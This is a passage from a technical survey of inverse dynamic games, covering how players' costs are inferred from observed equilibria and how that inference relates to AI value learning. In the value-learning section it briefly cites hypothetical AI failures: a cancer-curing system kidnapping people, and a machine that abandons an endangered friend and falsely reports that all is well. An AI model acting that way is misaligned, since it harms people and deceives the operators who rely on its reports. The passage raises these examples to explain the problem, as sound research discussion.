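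Pooling records can also hide errors, because players may switch equilibrium between records. In the lane change with a maximum shortfall of 3.2 metres after the first interval, one equilibrium has first moves of 4 and 11.8 metres, and another has 7.8 and 8. If the drivers play each equilibrium once, the average first moves are 5.9 and 9.9 metres. These are also the first moves in the equilibrium where the drivers share the limit equally, so an analyst who fitted one trajectory to both records would find an excellent match to the average. Checking each record separately would reveal an error of 1.9 metres in every first move.

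*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022) addresses a related problem, in which one agent doesn't know which of several modes of behaviour the others are following. The method uses Bayesian inference to estimate the mode from their actions. If N agents each have A possible modes, there are Aᴺ combinations, so five agents with three modes each give 243 combinations. To keep the computation manageable, the method assumes that the other agents all know the true mode and wrongly believe that the uncertain agent knows it too.

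Switches between equilibria during an interaction are even harder to handle. The particle filter of Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues allows for them but requires the players' costs to be known. If the costs are also unknown, a sudden change in behaviour might reflect a new equilibrium, a new preference or a corrected belief.

### Moving the costs to different dynamics

Another demanding test is to use the estimated costs with different dynamics, such as a heavier car or a slippery road. To measure the loss, *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* computes two equilibria under the new dynamics, one from the true costs and one from the estimated costs, and compares their outcomes using each player's true cost function.

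This loss can be small even if the estimated costs differ from the true ones. If both sets of costs produce the same policies under the original dynamics, a small change in the dynamics changes both sets of policies only slightly, so they remain close.

The lane change with no final time shows why the change must be small. There, a selfish driver 1 with a weight of 3 on the gap behaves just like a considerate one with a weight of 2 on the gap and 1 on driver 2's effort. Suppose driver 2 has a weight of 3 on the gap and no concern for driver 1's effort, and driver 2's brakes then become less effective:

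| Effectiveness of driver 2's braking | Driver 1's rate, selfish costs | Driver 1's rate, considerate costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 95% | 1.05x | 1.03x |
| 50% | 1.52x | 1.27x |

Here x is the current shortfall. After a 5% change, the wrong costs still predict driver 1's behaviour fairly well, but after a 50% change they don't.

For a game with N players and T steps, the paper proves that if the errors in the dynamics and costs are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the loss is at most of order

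ε T⁶ (Nξ²)^(O(T²)),

where ξ is greater than 1 and limits the size of the matrices and other quantities in the game. The bound is proportional to ε, but the constant can be enormous. With three players and 20 steps, Nξ² is more than 3. If the exponent were exactly T², the last factor alone would exceed 10¹⁹⁰. The result therefore shows how the loss scales with small errors, but it can't certify that a particular robot is safe.

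In a simulation of three cars at a junction, the median loss grew linearly until ε reached about 0.075 and then rose faster. When ε was 0.1, the cars no longer followed the original paths.

The researchers also computed an equilibrium for three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor, estimated costs from it, and used those costs to control the robots on other surfaces:

| Surface | Average loss over 10 runs | Error in the dynamics, ε |
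|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.77 | 0 |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

On paper and fabric, the loss rose by about 8.7 per unit of ε, which matches the linear prediction closely. On the wet floor it rose by about 14.8 per unit, because the wheels slipped and the robots failed to move.

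## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning and econometric estimation

Control engineers and roboticists developed most of the methods described so far. Computer scientists study the same problem under the name multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have their own tradition of estimating firms' costs from how they compete. Work in reinforcement learning usually describes the interaction as a *Markov game*, in which the players choose actions in each state and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each player maximises its total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step.

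### Reducing a game to single-agent problems

At a Nash equilibrium, each player can treat the others' strategies as a fixed part of the environment. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to avoid computing equilibria. They estimate every player's policy from the observed interactions. Then, for each player in turn, they hold the other players' policies fixed and apply a single-agent method.

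The residual method splits a game in the same way, but in an open-loop game it needs only the other players' recorded moves. Players in a Markov game react to the state, so the analyst needs their policies.

Fu and colleagues prove that if the single-agent method can match each player's true return to within ε, whatever the true reward is, then under the learned rewards no player could gain more than ε by abandoning the recorded behaviour. If the estimated policies have errors of at most c, the bound increases by a term proportional to Nc/(1 − γ)² for N players. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

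They tested the method on a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and another tries to push it away. With the learned behaviour, the most either agent could gain by deviating was about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrations and 41 for random play. But the first agent's average return was −6.5, against −3.8 in the demonstrations. A small gain from deviating shows that the behaviour is close to some equilibrium, which may not be the one in the demonstrations.

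### What a solo model leaves out

The analyst can recover driver 1's weight in the lane change without knowing driver 2's, but predicting what will happen is another matter. A model that contains only driver 1 predicts shortfalls of 7.6 and 3.8 metres, where the game gives 4 and 1. (Per metre of starting shortfall, that is 0.40 and 0.20 instead of 0.21 and 0.05.) Replaying driver 2's recorded moves fixes this prediction, but only while nothing changes:

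| Assumption about driver 2 | Shortfalls in the recorded situation (m) | Starting shortfall doubled (m) | Driver 1 replaced by an indifferent driver (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 7.6, 3.8 | 15.2, 7.6 | 19, 19 |
| Repeats the recorded moves | 4, 1 | 11.6, 4.8 | 9, 7 |
| Plays the game with a weight of 2 | 4, 1 | 8, 2 | 5.2, 1.7 |

Predictions under changed conditions therefore need both drivers' costs and a new equilibrium.

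Even a correct single-agent estimate can fail to describe a player's strategic preferences. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach a junction and each can swerve or go straight. Their demonstrations follow an equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Their method learned a reward of about 0.26 for driver 1's swerving, regardless of what driver 2 does. If a new driver 2 always swerved, the real driver 1 would go straight, but a driver 1 with the learned reward would still swerve.

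The lane-change estimate avoids this problem because the analyst chose features on the assumption that driver 1 cares about the shortfall, whoever causes it. One weight therefore covers situations that never occurred. If the analyst drops this assumption and uses a table with a separate reward for every combination of actions, the record provides no information about the rewards for combinations that nobody played.

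### Maximum entropy

Real drivers don't repeat a manoeuvre exactly. *Maximum-entropy* inference allows for this by making costlier behaviour less likely without ruling it out. For driver 1, with driver 2's moves fixed, the probability density of a pair of moves is

p(a₀, a₁) = exp(−J₁)/Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1. Opening 4 metres in the first interval instead of 5 raises driver 1's cost from 21.5 to 23, so it is e^(−1.5), or 22%, as likely. Many distributions can reproduce the average value of each feature in the data. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it adds the least further structure.

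*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to games with continuous states and actions. For open-loop games, it gives each player a separate distribution and chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely. For feedback games, it first substitutes the other players' policies into the dynamics. Computing Z requires integrating over every feasible trajectory, so the paper approximates the cost by a quadratic function around the recorded trajectory.

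They prove that the estimated and true weights give the same expected costs if the average features in the data equal those expected under the model. Data from an exact equilibrium violate this condition. Driver 1's expected cost under the model is 22.5, because the model includes some scatter, while the cost in the record is 21.5. If the analyst fixes the weight on effort at 1, maximum likelihood gives driver 1 a weight of 1.06 on the gap, since a higher weight makes tightly clustered moves more likely. Adding exact copies of the record doesn't change the estimate. The method suits people whose behaviour varies as the model describes.

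Inga and colleagues simulated two players who tilt the same beam to control a rolling ball. In the linear feedback version, player 1's estimated weight on the beam's angle was −0.375, although the true weight was 1. The estimated game still reproduced the states to within 1.3% of their peak values and the actions to within 3.2%. The Nash methods were also sensitive to noise. When the noise had one-hundredth of the signal's power, their errors in the actions were between 29% and 38% of the peak.

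A third version of the method, for players who minimise the sum of their costs, had an error of under 2% at the same noise level, but it could not recover the difference between the players' costs. It estimated a weight of about 10 on the ball's position for both players, when the true weights were 20 and 1.

### Game solvers and neural networks

A maximum-entropy game can also have a feedback equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random from a distribution that depends on the current state. In the last interval of the lane change, driver 1's move would be Gaussian with a mean of x₁/4, as in the ordinary feedback game, and a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. Driver 2's would have a mean of x₁/2 and a smaller standard deviation, 0.58 metres, because driver 2's cost rises faster as the move departs from its mean.

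Mehr and colleagues (2023) developed forward and inverse methods for such games. Their inverse method adjusts the cost weights until the resulting policies match the demonstrations, according to *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Niu and colleagues instead use a neural network that takes the agents' recent paths and a map of the scene and returns the weights of each agent's cost function. The same driver can therefore have different weights on a motorway ramp and on an open road.

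Their forward game penalizes departures from a reference policy, more strongly where the risk of collision is higher. They solve it through repeated linear-quadratic approximations and prove that each approximate game is well posed, which does not guarantee that the repetitions converge. The changing penalty also makes the weights harder to interpret, since an agent may keep its distance either because of its cost function or because it is following a reference policy that does so.

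Adversarial methods can work without a list of features or equations for the dynamics. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) train a network for each agent to distinguish recorded actions from those of simulated agents. The network's output contains the learned reward. The simulated agents are trained to increase this reward, the networks are retrained, and the cycle repeats until the networks can no longer distinguish the two kinds of action. The method assumes an equilibrium in which each agent's action is a noisy best response to the others' actions. Fu and colleagues point out that the method requires the game to have only one equilibrium.

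Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, keep a game solver but replace the hand-picked features with a network. They first learn how each agent moves when it takes no account of the others, giving a policy π̄ⱼ for agent j. They then assume that the agents' actual policies are a Nash equilibrium in which agent j minimises

Σₖ E[ℓ(sⱼ, aⱼ, sₖ, aₖ)] + KL(πⱼ ‖ π̄ⱼ).

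The network ℓ gives the cost of a pair of agents' states and actions, for instance when the two are about to collide. The second term keeps each agent close to its own habits. Because the solver is differentiable, the researchers can train ℓ directly on the demonstrations.

They used 50 simulated demonstrations of five agents crossing a shared space. In 100 new trials, a robot using the learned policy kept about as far from the others as one using the policy that generated the data, and its costs were similar. The individual policies did clearly worse. This is good evidence that a game structure reduces how much data a network needs. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the agents in the demonstrations were already avoiding each other. The individual policies may have learned some of that avoidance, which would leave less for ℓ to explain. All the agents also share one ℓ, so the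 method can't identify one driver as more considerate than another.

### Rewards consistent with one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which rewards are consistent with the data, instead of choosing one. Their main example is Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Suppose each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees them hunt stag together learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, which doesn't constrain any of their other rewards.

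One of the feasible rewards in the paper is this one, with hunter 1's reward first:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this table, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, which matches the observed play. One hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium, so robots trained on this table could settle there. In the real game, both would then get nothing, and the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching to stag.

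Freihaut and Ramponi prove a general version of this result. They consider any method that picks a non-constant reward consistent with one exactly observed Nash equilibrium, then trains agents to an equilibrium of that reward. In some Markov games, one of these agents could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating in the original game, which is the same order as the largest total reward a player could collect. More demonstrations of the same equilibrium don't help, because it is already observed exactly.

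A single-agent problem doesn't have this difficulty in the same form. It may have several optimal policies, but they all earn the same return, whereas a player's payoff can differ greatly between equilibria of a game.

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest assuming a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but every action has some chance of being chosen. This assumption plays the same role as maximum entropy. It makes the equilibrium unique in the games they consider, and in their experiments on simple games the recovered rewards created no new equilibria. However, we can still infer from the action probabilities only a player's average reward for each action, taken over the other player's actions.

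Different partners can separate these averages. Let p be hunter 1's gain from choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and q the gain when the partner hunts hare. The true values are 3 and −1. Suppose the analyst knows how random hunter 1's choices are. If one partner hunts stag 80% of the time and another 50%, hunter 1's choices reveal that

0.8p + 0.2q = 2.2 and 0.5p + 0.5q = 1,

which gives p = 3 and q = −1. The same remedy worked for the driver with four weights. Freihaut and Ramponi also show that one equilibrium is enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if each reward is a sum of one term for each player's action. That assumption would exclude Stag Hunt, where the value of hunting stag depends on the other hunter.

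### How much data these methods need

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs in a two-player game. It shows that for exact Nash equilibria, no finite number is always enough. For example, if one player always chooses action 2, the analyst learns that action 2 is at least as good for that player as action 1. If another player chooses action 1 once in a million times, the two actions must be equally good for that player, which is a much stronger conclusion. The analyst can't tell these two players apart with a reasonable number of observations.

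The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. The number of observations required then grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the set. Assuming only an approximate equilibrium also makes the problem solvable, but a tighter approximation requires more observations.

Liao and colleagues likewise estimate a set of rewards for Markov games between two players with opposed interests. A set shows the remaining ambiguity better than a single estimate does, but someone who wants to train a robot must still choose one reward from it. For records of continuous social behaviour, *MA-UITD* (2026) searches for one representative reward per agent that makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, without claiming that this reward is the true one.

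An analyst who can take part in the game can also test how the other player responds to different strategies. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study Stackelberg games, where one player leads and the other responds, as with a ranger patrol and a poacher. They construct a game in which, if the leader observes responses to only one fixed strategy, whichever it is, no algorithm can guarantee the leader a loss below a certain level with probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

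Their own algorithm varies the leader's strategy to make the follower's responses as informative as possible about its reward. Once an initial exploration phase is over, the leader's expected loss after K interactions is roughly proportional to 1/√K. They prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in general by more than logarithmic factors. The exploration phase can be long, because its length grows exponentially with how sharply the follower responds to differences in reward. In simulated patrols, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing an equilibrium. These results cover games with a single decision per round, and Bergerault and colleagues describe dynamic games as an open problem.

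### How these methods compare with the KKT methods

The approaches need different data and make different assumptions:

| Approach | Data | What the analyst must supply | Actions | Main strength or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKT residual | One accurate record of all states and actions may be enough | Dynamics and features | Continuous | Fast and convex, but noise in the states causes bias |
| Equilibrium-constrained | Noisy or partial records | Dynamics, features and type of equilibrium | Continuous | Tolerates noise, but may stop at a local solution |
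| Maximum entropy | Records that show how behaviour varies | Dynamics and features | Continuous or finite | Allows for imperfect play, but assumes a particular kind of randomness |
| Adversarial | Many demonstrations, and a simulator for practice | A network design | Continuous or finite | Needs no equations, but assumes a unique equilibrium |
| Feasible reward sets | Repeated observations of each state | Lists of states and actions | Finite | States the ambiguity openly, but scales badly |

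The scaling problem is severe because Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the number of joint actions. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state. KKT methods use derivatives instead of tables of joint actions, so they can handle five cars on a highway. But they need stronger assumptions, since a short list of smooth features has to describe everything the drivers want.

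The theorem about single equilibria also applies to KKT methods, but using only a few features can hide the ambiguity by excluding most of the rewards that would fit the observed behavior.

### Estimating firms' costs from market behaviour

Economists face the inverse problem when they study industries. They can see when a firm opens a plant, expands it or leaves the market, but rarely what those decisions cost. The firms play a dynamic game because a new plant changes the competition for years.

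Solving that game for every guess of the costs would take too long in many industries. In *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007) avoid solving it at all. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from the data how each firm acts in each state, and how the state then changes.
2. Use these policies to simulate the market many times, and add up the features of one firm's profit.
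3. Change that firm's policy slightly, leave its rivals' policies alone, and simulate again.
4. Find the cost parameters under which the changed policies don't pay.

In the notation of this subject, let σ be the estimated policies and σ′ the same policies with one change for player i. The last step is to

minimise Σ max(0, Jᵢ(σ; θᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ′; θᵢ))² over θᵢ,

where the sum runs over many such changes. If the costs are linear in the parameters, the simulated features don't depend on θᵢ, so the analyst runs the simulations only once.

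The open-loop lane change shows how this works. The recorded cost of driver 1 is ½(17θ₁ + 26). If driver 1 had opened 4 metres first instead of 5, the cost would have been ½(29θ₁ + 17). This change doesn't pay if θ₁ is at least 0.75. Each alternative gives such a limit:

| Alternative first moves (m) | Weights under which neither pays |
|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.75 to 1.38 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

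As the changes shrink, the range narrows to 1, and the inequalities become driver 1's KKT condition. Larger changes are still useful because they can show that the record is only a local equilibrium under a given weight.

The method also accounts for reactions without the extra term in the costate equation. In the feedback record, driver 1 opens 4.75 metres first. If driver 1 opened 10 centimetres more or less, the simulated driver 2 would follow the estimated policy and open half the remaining shortfall. Neither change would benefit driver 1 if the weight is between 0.98 and 1.02. The open-loop equations gave 0.90 for the same record.

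The first step carries most of the risk. The analyst usually has to pool data from many markets, which is valid only if firms in all of them play the same equilibrium. A poorly estimated policy also distorts every later step, as in the two-stage methods for feedback games.

Ryan (2012) applied this approach to American cement producers in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*. Ryan estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had raised the cost of entering the industry, which reduced competition. The resulting loss to producers and consumers was between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An analysis that ignored entry would have missed the harm to consumers and wrongly concluded that existing firms lost from the rules, when they gained from having fewer rivals.

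Several ideas appear in both traditions under different names. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed how to estimate a single decision-maker's preferences from the probabilities of its choices. In the most common version of such models, each option has a random component that only the decision-maker sees, and the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy inference. Economists attribute variation in choices to hidden circumstances, while machine learning researchers often attribute it to imperfect decisions. In *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, Su and Judd (2012) proposed solving for the parameters and the equilibrium together, as the equilibrium-constrained method does.

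### What each field could borrow

Engineers could borrow the economists' standard remedy for errors in regressors, an *instrumental variable*. This is a second quantity that is related to the true regressor but not to its error. In the lane change, a second camera could supply one. Suppose each camera misreads the final shortfall by 0.9 metres in either direction, independently of the other, and that four records contain every combination of errors. Let s₀ and s₁ be the total shortfalls still to come according to the first camera, and z₀ and z₁ the same totals according to the second. The estimate is

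θ̂₁ = Σ(a₀z₀ + a₁z₁) / Σ(s₀z₀ + s₁z₁) = 104/104 = 1.

With one camera, the residual method gave 0.94. Adding a second camera removes the bias if the two cameras' errors are independent, because the product of those errors then averages to zero. This keeps the residual method's speed and needs no joint estimate of the trajectory.

Economists also look for circumstances that change one firm's costs but not its rivals' preferences, such as a local rise in the price of fuel. Attaching a heavy trailer to driver 2's car would serve the same purpose in traffic, because it would make driver 2 less willing to change speed. The analyst could then see how driver 1 behaves with a different kind of partner without replacing driver 2.

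Another approach assumes less about the players. Barbara and colleagues describe work by Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) on advertising auctions, which assumes only that bidders learn from experience well enough to avoid regretting their bids on average. Many pairs of drivers meet once and have no time to learn, but such a model might describe robots that share a warehouse every day better than an exact equilibrium does.

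Economists could in turn use the methods for noisy states. Two-step estimators generally treat the recorded state of a market as correct, but an equilibrium-constrained fit could correct a misreported capacity as it corrected the misread shortfall. Experiments are harder to transfer, since a regulator can't close cement plants to see how the others respond. An online marketplace can vary its fees, though, and the sellers' responses would reveal more about their costs than years of trading under a single fee.

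## What recovered costs can say about human values

Engineers usually estimate a driver's costs to predict what that driver will do. Some AI researchers hope to use the same kind of inference to teach AI systems what people value. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. A system told only to cure cancer, for instance, might kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in that goal forbids it. Even a system that understood what its operators meant would still have to be built to pursue it.

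Inverse reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for the learning part. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell later proposed two uses: learning a skill from demonstrations, and identifying the reward that a natural system is optimising. The second use is much more demanding. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong reward is harmless in imitation if it helps the machine copy the expert, but matters when the aim is to learn someone's actual preferences.

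Inverse games are relevant to human values because people's behaviour depends both on what they want and on what other people's behaviour makes worthwhile. A buyer who would pay up to $300 for a used bicycle may open at $200 because she expects the seller to haggle. An observer who took the offer as her valuation would be $100 too low. With a game model, the observer can correct for this by working out which valuations would make $200 a sensible opening offer, given how sellers respond. The same correction applies to driver 1, whose estimated weight doesn't depend on how much driver 2 helps.

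### A cost function for one task

Driver 1's weight of 1 describes how that driver balances avoiding a tight gap against saving effort in one manoeuvre. The driver may have this weight because they fear a collision or because they want to impress a driving examiner.

If an AI system controlled both cars and tried to serve driver 1 by minimising J₁, it would make driver 2 open all 19 metres in the first interval. This would lower J₁ from 21.5 to zero but raise J₂ from 69 to 180.5. Driver 1 might be appalled to see another car brake so hard, but we couldn't detect that concern for driver 2's effort from an open-loop record. The recovered cost is therefore a bad objective for a system that controls more than driver 1 did, even though it predicts the original manoeuvre perfectly.

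Soares quotes Russell's general warning that a system that optimises only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Soares also argues that observations may not capture what people care about. For example, an operator might ask a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator. If the operator believes the report, they may prefer what they observe to what they would have observed if the friend were safe.

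Watching people in more situations helps an observer infer their values. In the repeated form of inverse reinforcement learning studied by Jiang, Singh and a co-author, an agent acts for one person in a sequence of tasks and receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises that person. But de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than they can ever show in action. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure that generates them. For example, an observer who knows that a driver keeps a wide gap for the sake of a child in the back seat can predict a good deal about how the driver would choose a car or a school. This works only to the extent that a person's values are coherent, and Soares describes human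 preferences as often contradictory.

### Preferences and the procedure behind the behaviour

A deeper problem is that people don't always act in their own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that an observer knows the policy π exactly in every state, and ask which pairs satisfy p(R) = π.

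Any reward function R can explain a person's policy π if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores R and always returns π. This is true even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd pairs come close to the minimum:

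- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward's sign reversed

Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs is only slightly more complex than π. A realistic pair is more complex still, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts and why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that π doesn't contain this information. Judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

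Choosing the simplest pair also doesn't separate a realistic pair (p, R) from its opposite, (−p, −R). Here −p treats any reward as p would treat the negative of that reward, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and they are about equally simple.

Their appendix uses a poker game to show that opposite goals can explain the same action. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

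### The equilibrium concept as a planner

In an inverse game, the equilibrium concept takes the place of the planner, because it turns the players' costs into behaviour. The exact record of the lane change fits several procedures:

| Assumed procedure | What the drivers seem to want | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash equilibrium | Weights on the gap of 1 and 2 | Exact |
| Feedback Nash equilibrium | Weights on the gap of 1.11 and 2.10 | Close |
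| Minimising the sum of both costs | Effort costs driver 1 twice as much as driver 2, who may not mind the gap at all | Exact |
| Each driver picks its own worst option | Both drivers enjoy tight gaps and effort | Exact |
| Habit | Anything | Exact |

The third row comes from a total cost of

½ [2(x₁² + x₂²) + 2(a₀² + a₁²) + b₀² + b₁²].

Setting its derivatives to zero gives a₀ = x₁ + x₂ and b₀ = 2(x₁ + x₂), the same conditions the original drivers satisfied. The weight of 2 on the gap is the sum of the two drivers' weights, and all of it could belong to driver 1. Driver 2 would then look generous, whereas in the first row driver 2 looks anxious about the gap.

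A new situation could distinguish some of these readings. If driver 2 didn't mind the gap, he or she would not open it in the Nash equilibrium but would still help under cooperation. But to run this test, the analyst would already have to know that the driver didn't mind. No situation could distinguish the readings in the first and fourth rows, because they always predict the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Inverse games already rely on some of these assumptions. For example, fixing the weight on effort at 1 assumes that drivers dislike effort, which rules out the fourth row. That assumption seems safe, even though no record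 of driving could prove it.

The argument shows that some assumption about the procedure is unavoidable, but other kinds of evidence can make one assumption more plausible than another. An experimenter could pay people according to known costs, see which equilibrium concept predicts their moves, and then assume the same concept for drivers, though people may not reason the same way in both settings. Alice's case suggests looking at how she reached her decision. If her calculation used only the cards, she was after the money. With a computer program, this might mean reading the code, but with a person, the observer would have to know what her brain activity represents.

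### How nearly right the assumption must be

Any usable assumption about human decisions will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred costs. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this for single agents in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any departure from it. A learner that assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, still learns a reward with the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. But to rank all policies correctly, the learner must be right about everything except how noisy the person's choices are.

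None of the standard models could guarantee the right optimal policies when the learner had the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that even a nearly correct value can give badly wrong results, though they had earlier presumed otherwise. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

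To see why, add the following term to a reward, where s is the current state, s′ the next one and Φ any function of the state:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a discount factor of γ, these terms cancel over time and leave only −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. The new reward therefore explains behaviour exactly as well as the old one. But if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.98, the terms no longer cancel under the person's discount factor, and 0.01Φ remains at every later step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

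This result describes the worst case when the reward can take any form. The error was much smaller in the lane-change example. When driver 1 counted the second interval at half its value and the analyst didn't know, the estimated weight was 0.90 instead of 1. A reward with a single feature can't include a large Φ. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is still allowed. A short list of features limits the error from a wrong discount factor, but it raises the risk of leaving out something like driver 1's strong dislike of making another car brake.

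The result on dynamics matters particularly for games because driver 2's strategy is part of driver 1's environment. An analyst who is slightly wrong about that strategy, or about what driver 1 believes it to be, has the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that, when rewards are unrestricted, even a tiny error of this kind removes the guarantee. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

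### Adding up different people's costs

A machine that serves several people has to weigh one person's costs against another's. Behaviour doesn't supply the exchange rate, because each person's costs have their own arbitrary scale. In the lane change, the choice of scale affects which outcome has the lowest total cost:

| What the machine minimises | Driver 1's first move (m) | Driver 2's first move (m) |
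|---|---|---|
| J₁ + J₂, with each weight on effort fixed at 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| The sum after scaling each driver's weights to add up to 1 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| J₁ + 10J₂ | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| 10J₁ + J₂ | 1.6 | 16.1 |

All four rows are consistent with the same record. The first two use normalisations that researchers choose for convenience, and even between these, the amount driver 1 should do differs by 1.7 metres. The choice of normalisation is harmless in estimation, but it becomes a judgement about fairness once somebody adds the costs together.

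One way to avoid the comparison is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Rescaling one player's cost multiplies every such product by the same number, so the best choice stays the same. If the open-loop equilibrium is the outcome without an agreement, the drivers would first open 5.7 and 10.8 metres, and their costs would fall to 19.7 and 65.7. But because gains are measured from the equilibrium, this solution favours whoever was already doing well there.

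Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, settle the scale by assuming that each person's utilities over the available options add up to 1. Even then, watching people's choices may not be enough. Suppose two flatmates want a robot to cook for them both:

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Flatmate 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
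| Total | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

When the two people choose freely, one always cooks curry and the other pasta, so the robot never learns that soup would suit them both. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind the loss grows in proportion to time. They suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices. With M options, the best possible total is then at most of order √(M log M) times what the robot achieves.

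The robot would also need to know whom to include. Soares asks whether children, animals and future people count, and the robot could not learn the answer from any record of behaviour.

### When the learner is a player

So far the analyst has been an outsider whom the players ignore. People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both see the state and choose actions, and both receive the same reward,

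R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and learns from what the human does. Such games are also known as *assistance games*. Because the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee will fetch some, without wanting coffee itself.

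In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
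| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

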